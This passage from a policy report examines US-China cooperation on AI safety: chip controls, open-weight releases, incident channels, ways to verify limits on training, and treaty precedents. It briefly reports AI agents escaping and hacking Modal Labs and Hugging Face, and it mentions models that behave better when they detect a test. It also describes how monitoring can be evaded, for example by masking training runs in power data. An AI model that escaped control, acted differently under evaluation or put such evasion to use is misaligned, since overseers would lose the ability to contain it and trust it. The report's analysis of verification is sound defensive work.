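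Governments could help the people who would have to compare test methods by approving a list of participants in advance and promising not to treat agreed exchanges as suspicious, or by holding meetings in a third country. These steps would help officials and senior scientists more than a graduate student who wonders whether a joint paper will prevent her from getting a visa.

American protectionism can affect allies too. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI for testing before release. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with Washington's protectionism. China is unlikely to get early access to models if Britain can't rely on it.

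### Models that nobody can recall

Most rules about dangerous products assume that a regulator can act after a problem appears. An agreement on open-weight models would have to work before release, because a single careless release could undo years of restraint by everyone else.

Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. Open models attract foreign developers who might distrust a service run from China, and other companies can host the models, so Moonshot and Alibaba don't have to buy the chips to do it. American officials also increasingly favor open models. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more of them to counter China, so Washington might not want strict limits on releasing them either.

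Beijing's draft controls would do little to slow open-source releases. They would exempt technology that is already public and give companies near-automatic licenses for most new open-source models. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Under these rules, a company could release a powerful model to the whole world more easily than it could install an unpublished one on a single foreign customer's servers. This makes sense as a way to keep control of Chinese technology, but not as a way to contain a dangerous ability.

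Yuyuan Tantian defends openness on safety grounds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many governments and researchers check a model for themselves. American and British testers have used this advantage. But finding a flaw in an open model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

A workable agreement would probably not restrict most open models. Developers could test the few most capable ones for hacking and biological misuse, share the results, and wait a set time before publishing the weights. Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for a brief period. The hard case would be a model that failed the test when a rival was about to publish an equally capable one.

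### Disputes that reach beyond AI

The choice of venue is political, because China prefers the UN and the United States prefers smaller groups or direct talks. Taiwan's status complicates the choice further. Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, so it would be an obvious participant in any scheme to track them, but Beijing opposes its membership in bodies made up of states and has kept it out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly since 2017. Taiwan does belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, as the "economy" of Chinese Taipei. An AI body could copy that formula or deal with the chipmaker TSMC as a company. Neither arrangement would help if a crisis over Taiwan led Beijing to break off talks.

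Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI. Research that makes an agent follow orders more reliably could make a chatbot safer and a drone more useful. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 governments backed a voluntary declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined to sign it. Negotiators could exclude weapons from an agreement and still cover civilian models that escape human control, though each side would suspect the other of reclassifying its riskiest projects as military.

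Human rights concerns make including China especially difficult for democracies. The United States has blacklisted Chinese companies, including the AI developer SenseTime, for helping to surveil Uyghurs in Xinjiang. If a government gave Chinese regulators its methods for monitoring users, it might help them find dissidents. Sharing a test for biological misuse would carry much less of that risk.

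Seeming to yield also hurts leaders politically at home. In Washington, the House has passed a bill to restrict remote access to chips, and some senators want Congress to review licenses for selling AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Congress can also stop cooperation altogether. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. Xi does not face a hostile legislature, but his government has for years presented technological self-reliance as a national duty. Allowing foreign inspectors into a Chinese data center would be hard to reconcile with that, especially while Washington was tightening its controls.

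### Whether restriction and cooperation can coexist

Amodei argues that the United States can restrict China's access to chips and cooperate with China on safety at the same time. Bessent adds that the American lead makes China willing to negotiate. China's government replies that containment destroys the trust needed for cooperation. Events in autumn 2026 tested both positions.

| Date | Restriction | Cooperation |
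|---|---|---|
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distillation | – |
| 25 September | – | White House announces an AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 16 October | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies | – |
| 10 November | – | Bessent says he expects an exchange of testing practices |
| 16 November | US issues its rule on remote access to chips | – |
| 19 November | The remote-access rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI |

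The new US chip rule came out on the Monday that Trump left for Asia. On Tuesday, China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On Wednesday, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, and on Thursday he met Trump for an hour.

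Beijing's protests did not stop the presidents from talking about AI, and Xi asked for more communication on its security risks. In September, the two governments announced the incident channel 17 days after the distillation advisory. This is good evidence against the claim that containment makes all cooperation impossible. The Treasury Department even takes part in both, since it helped write the chip rule, according to BIS (2026), and its secretary, Bessent, leads the AI talks.

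But the meeting is weak evidence that restrictions do no harm. China was hosting the summit and would have embarrassed itself by canceling. Both presidents also wanted to protect their trade truce. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the dispute over chips is unresolved. The rule had done little damage by then, because data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. China could still retaliate, and nobody knows what Xi would have offered without the rule. Neither side announced an exchange of test methods in Shenzhen, and there is no public record of the promised November round of the dialogue.

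Trump has suggested that restrictions can strain relations with China. Asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, he said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for four decades, but Washington and Moscow still agreed to limit nuclear tests and missiles. Those agreements did not require either side to trust the other's intentions. However, the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. A deal to slow AI development now would require China to hold back while it is behind and while the United States is restricting the chips it needs to catch up.

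Whether Amodei's combination can work probably depends on what Washington asks for. It looks workable for requests such as sending a warning about an escaped model or comparing tests for biological misuse, which China can do without giving up its hopes of catching up. Beijing's objection is much stronger against a joint slowdown, because the chip controls would then determine who stayed ahead.

A lead in AI could help Washington negotiate a slowdown if it offered to relax some export controls in exchange. But if Congress gains the power to review chip licenses, a president might not be able to deliver on that offer.

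## What rivals can safely share and what they can verify

A government that wants to exempt safety work from its technology controls has to decide which exchanges are safe. Whether to believe a rival's promises is a separate question. China could use a good British test method whether or not Britain trusted China, so Britain would mainly worry about what else the method might help China do. A Chinese promise to slow down training would reveal no sensitive technology, but other countries couldn't rely on it unless they could check it.

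### Four ways sharing can backfire

Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and 21 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, studied the risks of sharing in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety research also makes models more powerful.
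- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

Bucknall and his co-authors apply these criteria to four areas of research. They judge cooperation on verification methods and protocols to be less challenging than cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents, and they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems and usually doesn't improve the systems. But a rival could use a shared computing cluster to train a harmful model as easily as a safe one, and some evaluations involve secrets about weapons or hacking.

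Even the easier areas carry some risk. Inspectors could learn about a data center's security, and a rival could plant a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They do not weigh the risks against the benefits, and they do not think governments should avoid the harder areas altogether.

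### From an incident notice to a better training method

The same criteria can help governments judge specific exchanges.

Incident notices are the easiest information for rivals to share safely. OpenAI's agents hacked into the companies Modal Labs and Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A notice of when the agents escaped and what kind of system they attacked would not help anyone build a better model. The sender could withhold details of the flaw the agents used until the software's developer had fixed it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that incident reporting and risk management may be safer subjects than technical methods.

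An evaluation protocol is nearly as safe to share. Testers following one might record the model's version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and what counted as success. The sensitive part is how testers draw out a model's full ability. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival that learned an unpublished technique like this could use it to improve its own models. Governments could share the rules for recording tests and keep such techniques secret.

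Test questions about dangerous abilities are much riskier to share. If a test asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the questions could show a terrorist which steps matter, and the answers would be even more dangerous. A rival could also use the test to measure its progress toward a model with this ability. The two countries could instead agree on subjects and difficulty, write their own questions, and report only whether a model passed a threshold. Or one country could run the other's test inside a sealed system that kept the questions hidden. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early prototypes suggest this is possible.

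The hardest methods to decide whether to share are those that make models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it better at following instructions, which helped turn chatbots into popular products. The basic method has been public for years, so sharing it now reveals nothing new.

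If an American company found a reliable way to keep AI agents within set limits, sharing it could help Chinese companies prevent escapes that might otherwise reach American hospitals. But it could also let those companies put many more agents to work. The case for sharing would be strongest if they were going to deploy those agents anyway, because the method would then mostly make the agents safer.

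### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival companies and countries have discussed what is worth sharing. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries and led to an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

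The contributors to the 2026 edition include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part, but nobody on the contributor list is identified as being from CAISI, the American institute.

Casper and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest" where companies and countries risk little by working together. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. Their priorities include agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting and secure facilities for outside testers. They also want hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets.

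According to the consensus, cooperation on research priorities often comes at "little to no competitive cost". That is probably true of most incident reports but less true of some other proposals. For example, Casper and colleagues recommend shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, but a detailed filter could also show a weapons program which material is useful. The consensus is a research agenda, so none of the companies or governments involved has promised to carry it out.

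### What Washington shared with Moscow

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. But when China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that China would learn too much about American weapons. The decision to share a safety device can therefore depend more on how much detail the rival needs than on what the device does.

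The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They used commercial encryption equipment, so neither had to reveal its own codes. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that American warplanes were flying to help the USS Liberty, which Israel had attacked, and were not joining the war. The planned US-China incident channel could carry a similar message about an escaped AI agent.

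The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet captains to avoid collisions, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss problems. The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain whose ship was nearly rammed could see the violation himself. Violations of a similar agreement on AI agents could be harder to detect, because the victim may not notice the intrusion or may not know who was running the agent.

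None of these arrangements limited anyone's arsenal. Limits required measurement, and agreeing on how to measure took longer. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear test at the other's site, which helped resolve the dispute. American and Chinese scientists could likewise try out monitoring equipment in each other's data centers before either government accepted a limit on AI.

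### How inspectors would check a limit on training

If the United States and China agreed to cap the number of calculations used to train any model, inspectors would have to check known data centers and look for hidden ones.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Claims that conflict with other records | Anything missing from all the records | Usable now, but weak alone |
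| Chip counts | Large numbers of missing chips | Chips sold before tracking began or made secretly | Possible with more engineering |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centers | Small or disguised ones | Usable now for large sites |
| Power meters | The rhythm of a training run | What the model is learning | Tested in simulations |
| On-site inspections | Missing or fake chips | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Usable now, but slow and costly |
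| Hardware records | False claims about a training run | Chips without the recording system | Years away |

Under a system of declarations, each government would list its large data centers, chips and planned training runs, and inspectors would compare the lists with other evidence. Existing rules require little of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

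Tracking AI chips would start at the factories, because TSMC dominates production and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. China also makes some AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants. The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

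Timing a chip's replies can also help verify its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective. However, inspectors do not yet use it for export controls, and it reveals little about chips in transit or storage.

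**Power meters.** A meter on a data center's power supply could show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering questions produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the adapted technique detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

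That rate applies to five-minute observations, so a data center that did no training would still set off nearly three false alarms a day. Inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's readings together. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. Over a day, their method still caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, hiding training this way took between 93% and 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. The results are promising, but real data centers may be messier than the simulations.

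**On-site inspections.** Inspectors can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If one server in twenty were fake, a sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time, but the inspectors would have to recognize it. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and deceiving inspectors with replica servers. The replicas did not work but carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying everyone's identity and checking that the equipment runs. They consider video inspections less reliable, partly because a cheat could fake the video with AI.

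**Hardware records.** Hardware records could show inspectors what a company's chips computed in the past, which they can't learn by counting the chips. While a company trained a model, its chips would save digital fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a short part of the run, repeat it on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A company that had declared a small run but performed a large one would struggle to produce a matching record.

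*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that these systems would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If companies started now, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2034. Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, so Beijing is unlikely to trust an American chip to verify compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a computing cluster that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

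*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as verification methods. These need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Protecting a whistleblower would be especially difficult if the government itself were cheating.

### How small a hidden data center could be

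Satellites can usually find a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs large cooling equipment. In one sample described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated search of satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

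Whether this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The superintelligence draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, while two other proposals put the limit at 10²⁷. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a hidden cluster would reach these limits after roughly the following times:

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
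|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |

A container of chips could therefore break the stricter limit in less than a year, and nobody has a reliable way to find it from outside. The higher limit would be much easier to enforce, because only a very large site could break it in a useful time. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers.

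The easier limit would also become less useful over time. As researchers find more efficient training methods, producing a dangerous model will take fewer calculations. Governments would have to lower the limit, and smaller hidden sites could then break it.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Dario Amodei among the signatories.

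The statement says companies may need time to address new risks, but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they do not ask companies to slow down immediately. After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point on a podcast, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

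The signatories are mainly worried about AI that automates AI research, which is harder to monitor than a large training run. Research agents run on models that have already been trained, so power readings might not distinguish them from a chatbot serving customers. Counting a company's chips would not show how many were being used to design its next model.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having inspectors review the code and data that companies use for training. If an agreement limited training on AI-written text, for example, inspectors could search the data for it. But negotiators would struggle to define which improvements to ban, and the code could contain a company's most valuable secrets. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors read OpenAI's training code, and China would be just as protective of Moonshot's. Rivals therefore can't safely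 share their code for verification unless inspectors can check it without being able to copy or remember it. Scher and Thiergart add that verification may become very difficult if a highly capable AI is trying to defeat it.

### Which exchanges need trust

Many useful exchanges need no trust because the receiving country can check what it gets. If British testers sent China a better way to grade a hacking test, Chinese testers could try it on their own models. Britain would benefit if this helped a Chinese company find a dangerous flaw, and would lose little if the company ignored the advice. In the AI safety institutes' joint tests, each team could likewise rerun the others' code. In an article from the University of Technology Sydney, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that both governments have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software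 and third countries.

Incident notices need a little more trust. A government could hide an embarrassing failure because, as Zhang and Du note, disclosing a failure harms whoever discloses it. Still, an incomplete notice is often better than none, and the receiving country can check the part that concerns its own computers.

An agreement to slow down is different because a hidden breach could leave the other side worse off than no agreement would. In the race game, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Detection also has to be quick. If the American lead is only three months, an inspection every six months might not reveal a violation until China had caught up. A power meter that flagged a suspicious run within a day would be much more useful, provided it was installed at the right data center.

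The two governments could begin with a high limit that only very large data centers could break, and install meters at every declared site of that size. This could give each side some confidence that the other was not carrying out a huge training run at a declared site, and show whether the meters work outside a simulation. It would not stop a small secret project or the automated research that worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

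## Whether a coalition works if China joins late or never

Whether a coalition can wait for China depends on the task. Without China, it could invent better safety tests, but it could not keep dangerous open-weight models off the internet while Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. Economists use the theory of public goods to distinguish such tasks.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, suggests that AI safety may be a public good. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily keep to themselves. Companies pay for safety measures themselves but share the benefits with everyone, so they tend to invest too little.

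### Three types of public good

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good don't always add up. Sometimes only the largest one counts, and sometimes only the smallest. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, applied similar distinctions to cooperation between countries in a 2007 book, *Why Cooperate?*

The supply of a best-shot good depends only on the largest single contribution. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everybody. A new testing method works the same way. Suppose Britain, Japan and Canada each develop a way to spot models that behave better when they notice a test, and their methods catch 70%, 50% and 40% of such models. Once Britain publishes its method, every country can catch 70%. A Chinese method would improve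 on that only if it caught more than 70%. The coalition can do this work without China, though it might miss a good idea.

An aggregate good is the sum of all contributions, such as cuts in greenhouse gases. If ten members each report 20 AI incidents a year, the coalition has 200 cases to learn from. If China would have reported another 60, the coalition misses 23% of the possible total without it. The real loss could be larger, because Chinese models may fail in ways American ones don't.

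A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution to it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally lived in Somalia, and the disease might have survived if health workers there had not isolated him and vaccinated his contacts. Limits on open-weight models are similar. Suppose two developers refuse to publish any model that can solve more than 40 of the 100 tasks on a hacking test, while a third publishes models that solve up to 80. Criminals can then download a model that solves 80. That doesn't change if the two stricter developers lower their limit to 20, but if the third lowers its limit to 40, the best model criminals can download solves only 40. China could be the weakest link because it has several developers close to the frontier, unlike a country such as Norway, which has none.

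| Coalition task | Type | What the coalition loses without China |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a new test | Best shot | Little, unless Chinese scientists would have found a better one |
| Collecting incident data | Aggregate | Chinese developers' cases |
| Keeping dangerous abilities out of open-weight models | Weakest link | Most of the protection |
| Slowing frontier development | Weakest link | Most of the benefit once Chinese developers catch up |
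| Keeping a dangerous test secret | Weakest link among those who hold it | Nothing, since each new holder could leak it |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that no country can deal with global challenges alone. The claim is true of limits on open-weight models but not of test methods, which one good institute could supply to the whole world.

Hirshleifer also found that people neglect best-shot goods the most, because each hopes someone else will do the work. They neglect weakest-link goods less, because nobody else can make up for their carelessness. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. This pattern is mildly encouraging for a limit on open-weight models, but only if China wants the limit about as much as the other members do.

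In a more recent and less encouraging experiment, *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) asked groups to reach a threshold without telling them exactly where it was. This uncertainty did the most harm under the weakest-link rule, where the others cannot compensate for one low contributor. Governments face the same uncertainty about AI, since nobody knows how capable an open-weight model must be for its release to cause a disaster.

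### Four agreements that China joined late

| Agreement | Began | China joined | What probably drew China in | What its absence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | June 1991 | Aid, and a trade ban on outsiders | A short delay |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | July 1968 | March 1992 | Reputation, and France's decision to join | Reported help for Pakistan's bomb |
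| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | May 2004 | Status and access to nuclear technology | Reactor sales without the group's conditions |
| Basel Committee | December 1974 | March 2009 | A say in new banking rules | Little |

China came closest to being a founder of the Montreal Protocol on ozone. It sent observers to a preparatory meeting in Rome in May 1986 but did not sign the treaty the following year. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Zhao and Ortolano, describes a dispute inside the government. The State Planning Commission feared that the treaty would hold back the economy. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because countries outside the treaty would be unable to sell its members refrigerators made with CFCs, the main chemicals it controlled.

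The ministries agreed to hold out for money and technology. China and India could both have made far more CFCs, so other countries had to take them seriously, and in June 1990 the members created an aid fund. During the talks, negotiators also considered bringing forward the ban on exports to non-members by two years to encourage them to join, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report*. China joined on 14 June 1991.

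The delay probably did little damage. Industrialized countries cut their CFC use by 34% between 1986 and 1990 without China, according to Down To Earth's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons*. According to UNEP Ozone Secretariat data, China's use of the controlled chemicals had roughly doubled by 1991, presumably from 1986, the treaty's base year. But the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, so China would not have had to cut its use by then even if it had signed at once. China also took time to limit its use after joining. In 1996 its consumption was 65% above its own voluntary target, although by the end of 1999 it had met the treaty's binding freeze. The fund had approved about $1.58 billion for China by the end of 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

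The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and China qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964. China still condemned the treaty as discriminatory for two decades. By 1991 it wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, and France had announced that it would join, which would leave China the only one of the five outside the treaty. Joining also required little of China, since it could keep its weapons.

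China's absence from the NPT may have done lasting harm. The treaty forbids the five nuclear powers to help other countries get the bomb, but China had not yet joined in the early 1980s, when it reportedly gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. China has denied helping Pakistan build weapons. A design that apparently came from China later turned up in Libya. Joining the treaty did not immediately solve the problem, because in the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges.

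The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when exporting countries started meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales after India's 1974 nuclear test. Since 1992 the group has expected most buyers to accept international inspections at all their nuclear sites. While China was outside the group, it could sell Pakistan reactors without this condition. It signed a contract for a second reactor in May 2004, the month it joined, and later argued that an older deal with Pakistan covered two more. The group decides by consensus, which has allowed China to keep India out since 2016. Admitting a latecomer can therefore create a new problem by giving it a veto.

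Leading central banks founded the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and caused losses abroad. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. China joined in March 2009, after the financial crisis had weakened the case for excluding large emerging economies, because it wanted a say in the stricter rules that were coming. Its absence had done other countries little harm, because Chinese banks did limited business abroad for most of that time and each country gained from making its own banks safer. Before joining, China had also helped draft the committee's general principles in 1997 and issued capital rules based on the 8% minimum in 2004.

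These effects roughly fit the theory. One permissive exporter could undo much of what the other nuclear suppliers had achieved, while better bank rules helped each country that adopted them. The cases are less reassuring for AI, because China began as a minor player in two of these fields. It had almost no international banks in 1974, and it used a small share of the world's CFCs in 1987, though its share of ozone-depleting chemicals had reached 30% by 1997. An AI coalition without China would lack the second-largest AI power from the start.

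### What would make China join

China joined the Montreal Protocol much sooner than it joined the other agreements, probably because membership brought money and removed trade sanctions. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, reports Barrett's view that the sanctions made it costly to stay out and assured members that others would join.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join. Chips are the obvious counterpart in AI, but the United States already denies China the best ones for reasons unrelated to safety rules, and controls that would stay in place after China joined give it no reason to join. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, doesn't offer chips in return for safety testing either. To copy the Montreal Protocol, the United States would have to promise something like licenses for a limited number of chips if Chinese developers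 let outsiders test their models before release. Many in Congress would oppose that, and China could use the chips to catch up.

Anomaly also points out that companies could replace CFCs fairly cheaply, which made the treaty easier to accept. A government that holds back a frontier model has no similar substitute, so it would need to believe that its rivals were holding back too.

### Few members with strict rules, or many with weak ones

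Strict rules usually deter some countries from joining a treaty, and rules that every country can accept may not change their behavior much. Barrett has called this a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties.

Strict rules for some developers could prevent more or fewer dangerous releases than weak rules for all, depending on how much each set of rules reduces the risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 4% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, for an average of 0.40 such releases a year. Strict rules that bind six of them and cut each one's chance to 1% would reduce the average to 0.22, with 0.06 from the six members and 0.16 from the four outsiders. Weak rules that bind all ten would do better only if they cut each developer's chance below 2.2%.

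The strict group looks worse if its rules push risky work elsewhere, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". If the outsiders' chance rose to 6%, the average would be 0.30 releases a year, and weak rules for everyone would do better if they brought each developer's chance below 3%. But a broad body that requires no tests, such as China's WAICO, might leave the average close to 0.40.

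Climate agreements show how both approaches can fail. The Kyoto Protocol required emissions cuts only from 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without cutting their own. It wasn't strict in practice either, since about a decade after governments agreed on it, Canada's emissions were over 30% above its limit, according to Resources. The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country, but Barrett argues that it gives none of them enough assurance that the others will act, as reported in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

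The Montreal Protocol became both broad and fairly strict, but it took years. Rich countries made the first cuts, poorer ones got more time and money, and the members tightened the limits as substitutes improved. An AI coalition could likewise begin with binding tests in a few countries and set out in advance what others would gain by adopting them. However, extra time makes sense for a country that lacks cheap substitutes, but not for a developer that is about to publish a dangerous model.

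### Letting China join some parts

A coalition could include China in some tasks and not others. Any country could use the coalition's published tests, send incident notices and take part in crisis exercises. Governments with developers near the frontier would negotiate limits on open-weight models, and China would need an equal say because the limits would achieve little without China. A few close allies would keep their most sensitive tests to themselves, much as Washington once shared nuclear locks with Moscow but not warhead designs.

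China has joined an agreement in parts before. It accepted the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs in 1991, but didn't accept an amendment that also covered methyl bromide, a pesticide, until 2003. Agriculture and tobacco officials had worried about the effect on farmers, according to Zhao and Ortolano. China accepted two further amendments in 2010 and another in 2021. It was cutting CFCs even while it remained outside the pesticide rules.

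China could take what it wanted from the easy tiers and never enter the one that matters most. The ozone fund limited this risk by withholding money for further methyl bromide demonstration projects until China accepted the amendment. An AI coalition could publish its basic tests for everyone but invite a country to joint tests of unreleased models only if that country submitted its own. This would be a weak incentive if Beijing cared more about keeping its models secret than about joining the tests.

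Someone also has to pass information between the tiers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, or disclosure rules for sharing a safety principle while protecting the technical details. They think countries with advanced AI that are outside the main rivalries could take the lead, but note that the most advanced ones are all competing with each other. Singapore couldn't make China accept a limit, but it is a plausible go-between for testing methods. Although it has no leading developer, it works with the American and British institutes and has hosted scientists from both sides.

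Beijing may also dislike being outside the inner tier. It would have less reason to complain if the coalition defined that tier by the secrets involved and kept most democracies out too. A rule that excluded only China would look like the "exclusive groups" Beijing has opposed since 2023.

### What waiting would risk

AI may move too fast for China to join late. China took almost four years to join the Montreal Protocol, and between 23 and 35 years to join the other three. Even four years is a long time in AI. A delay as long as Montreal's that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would last until December 2026. Blomquist and colleagues expect coordination to be far harder once companies have deployed dangerous systems.

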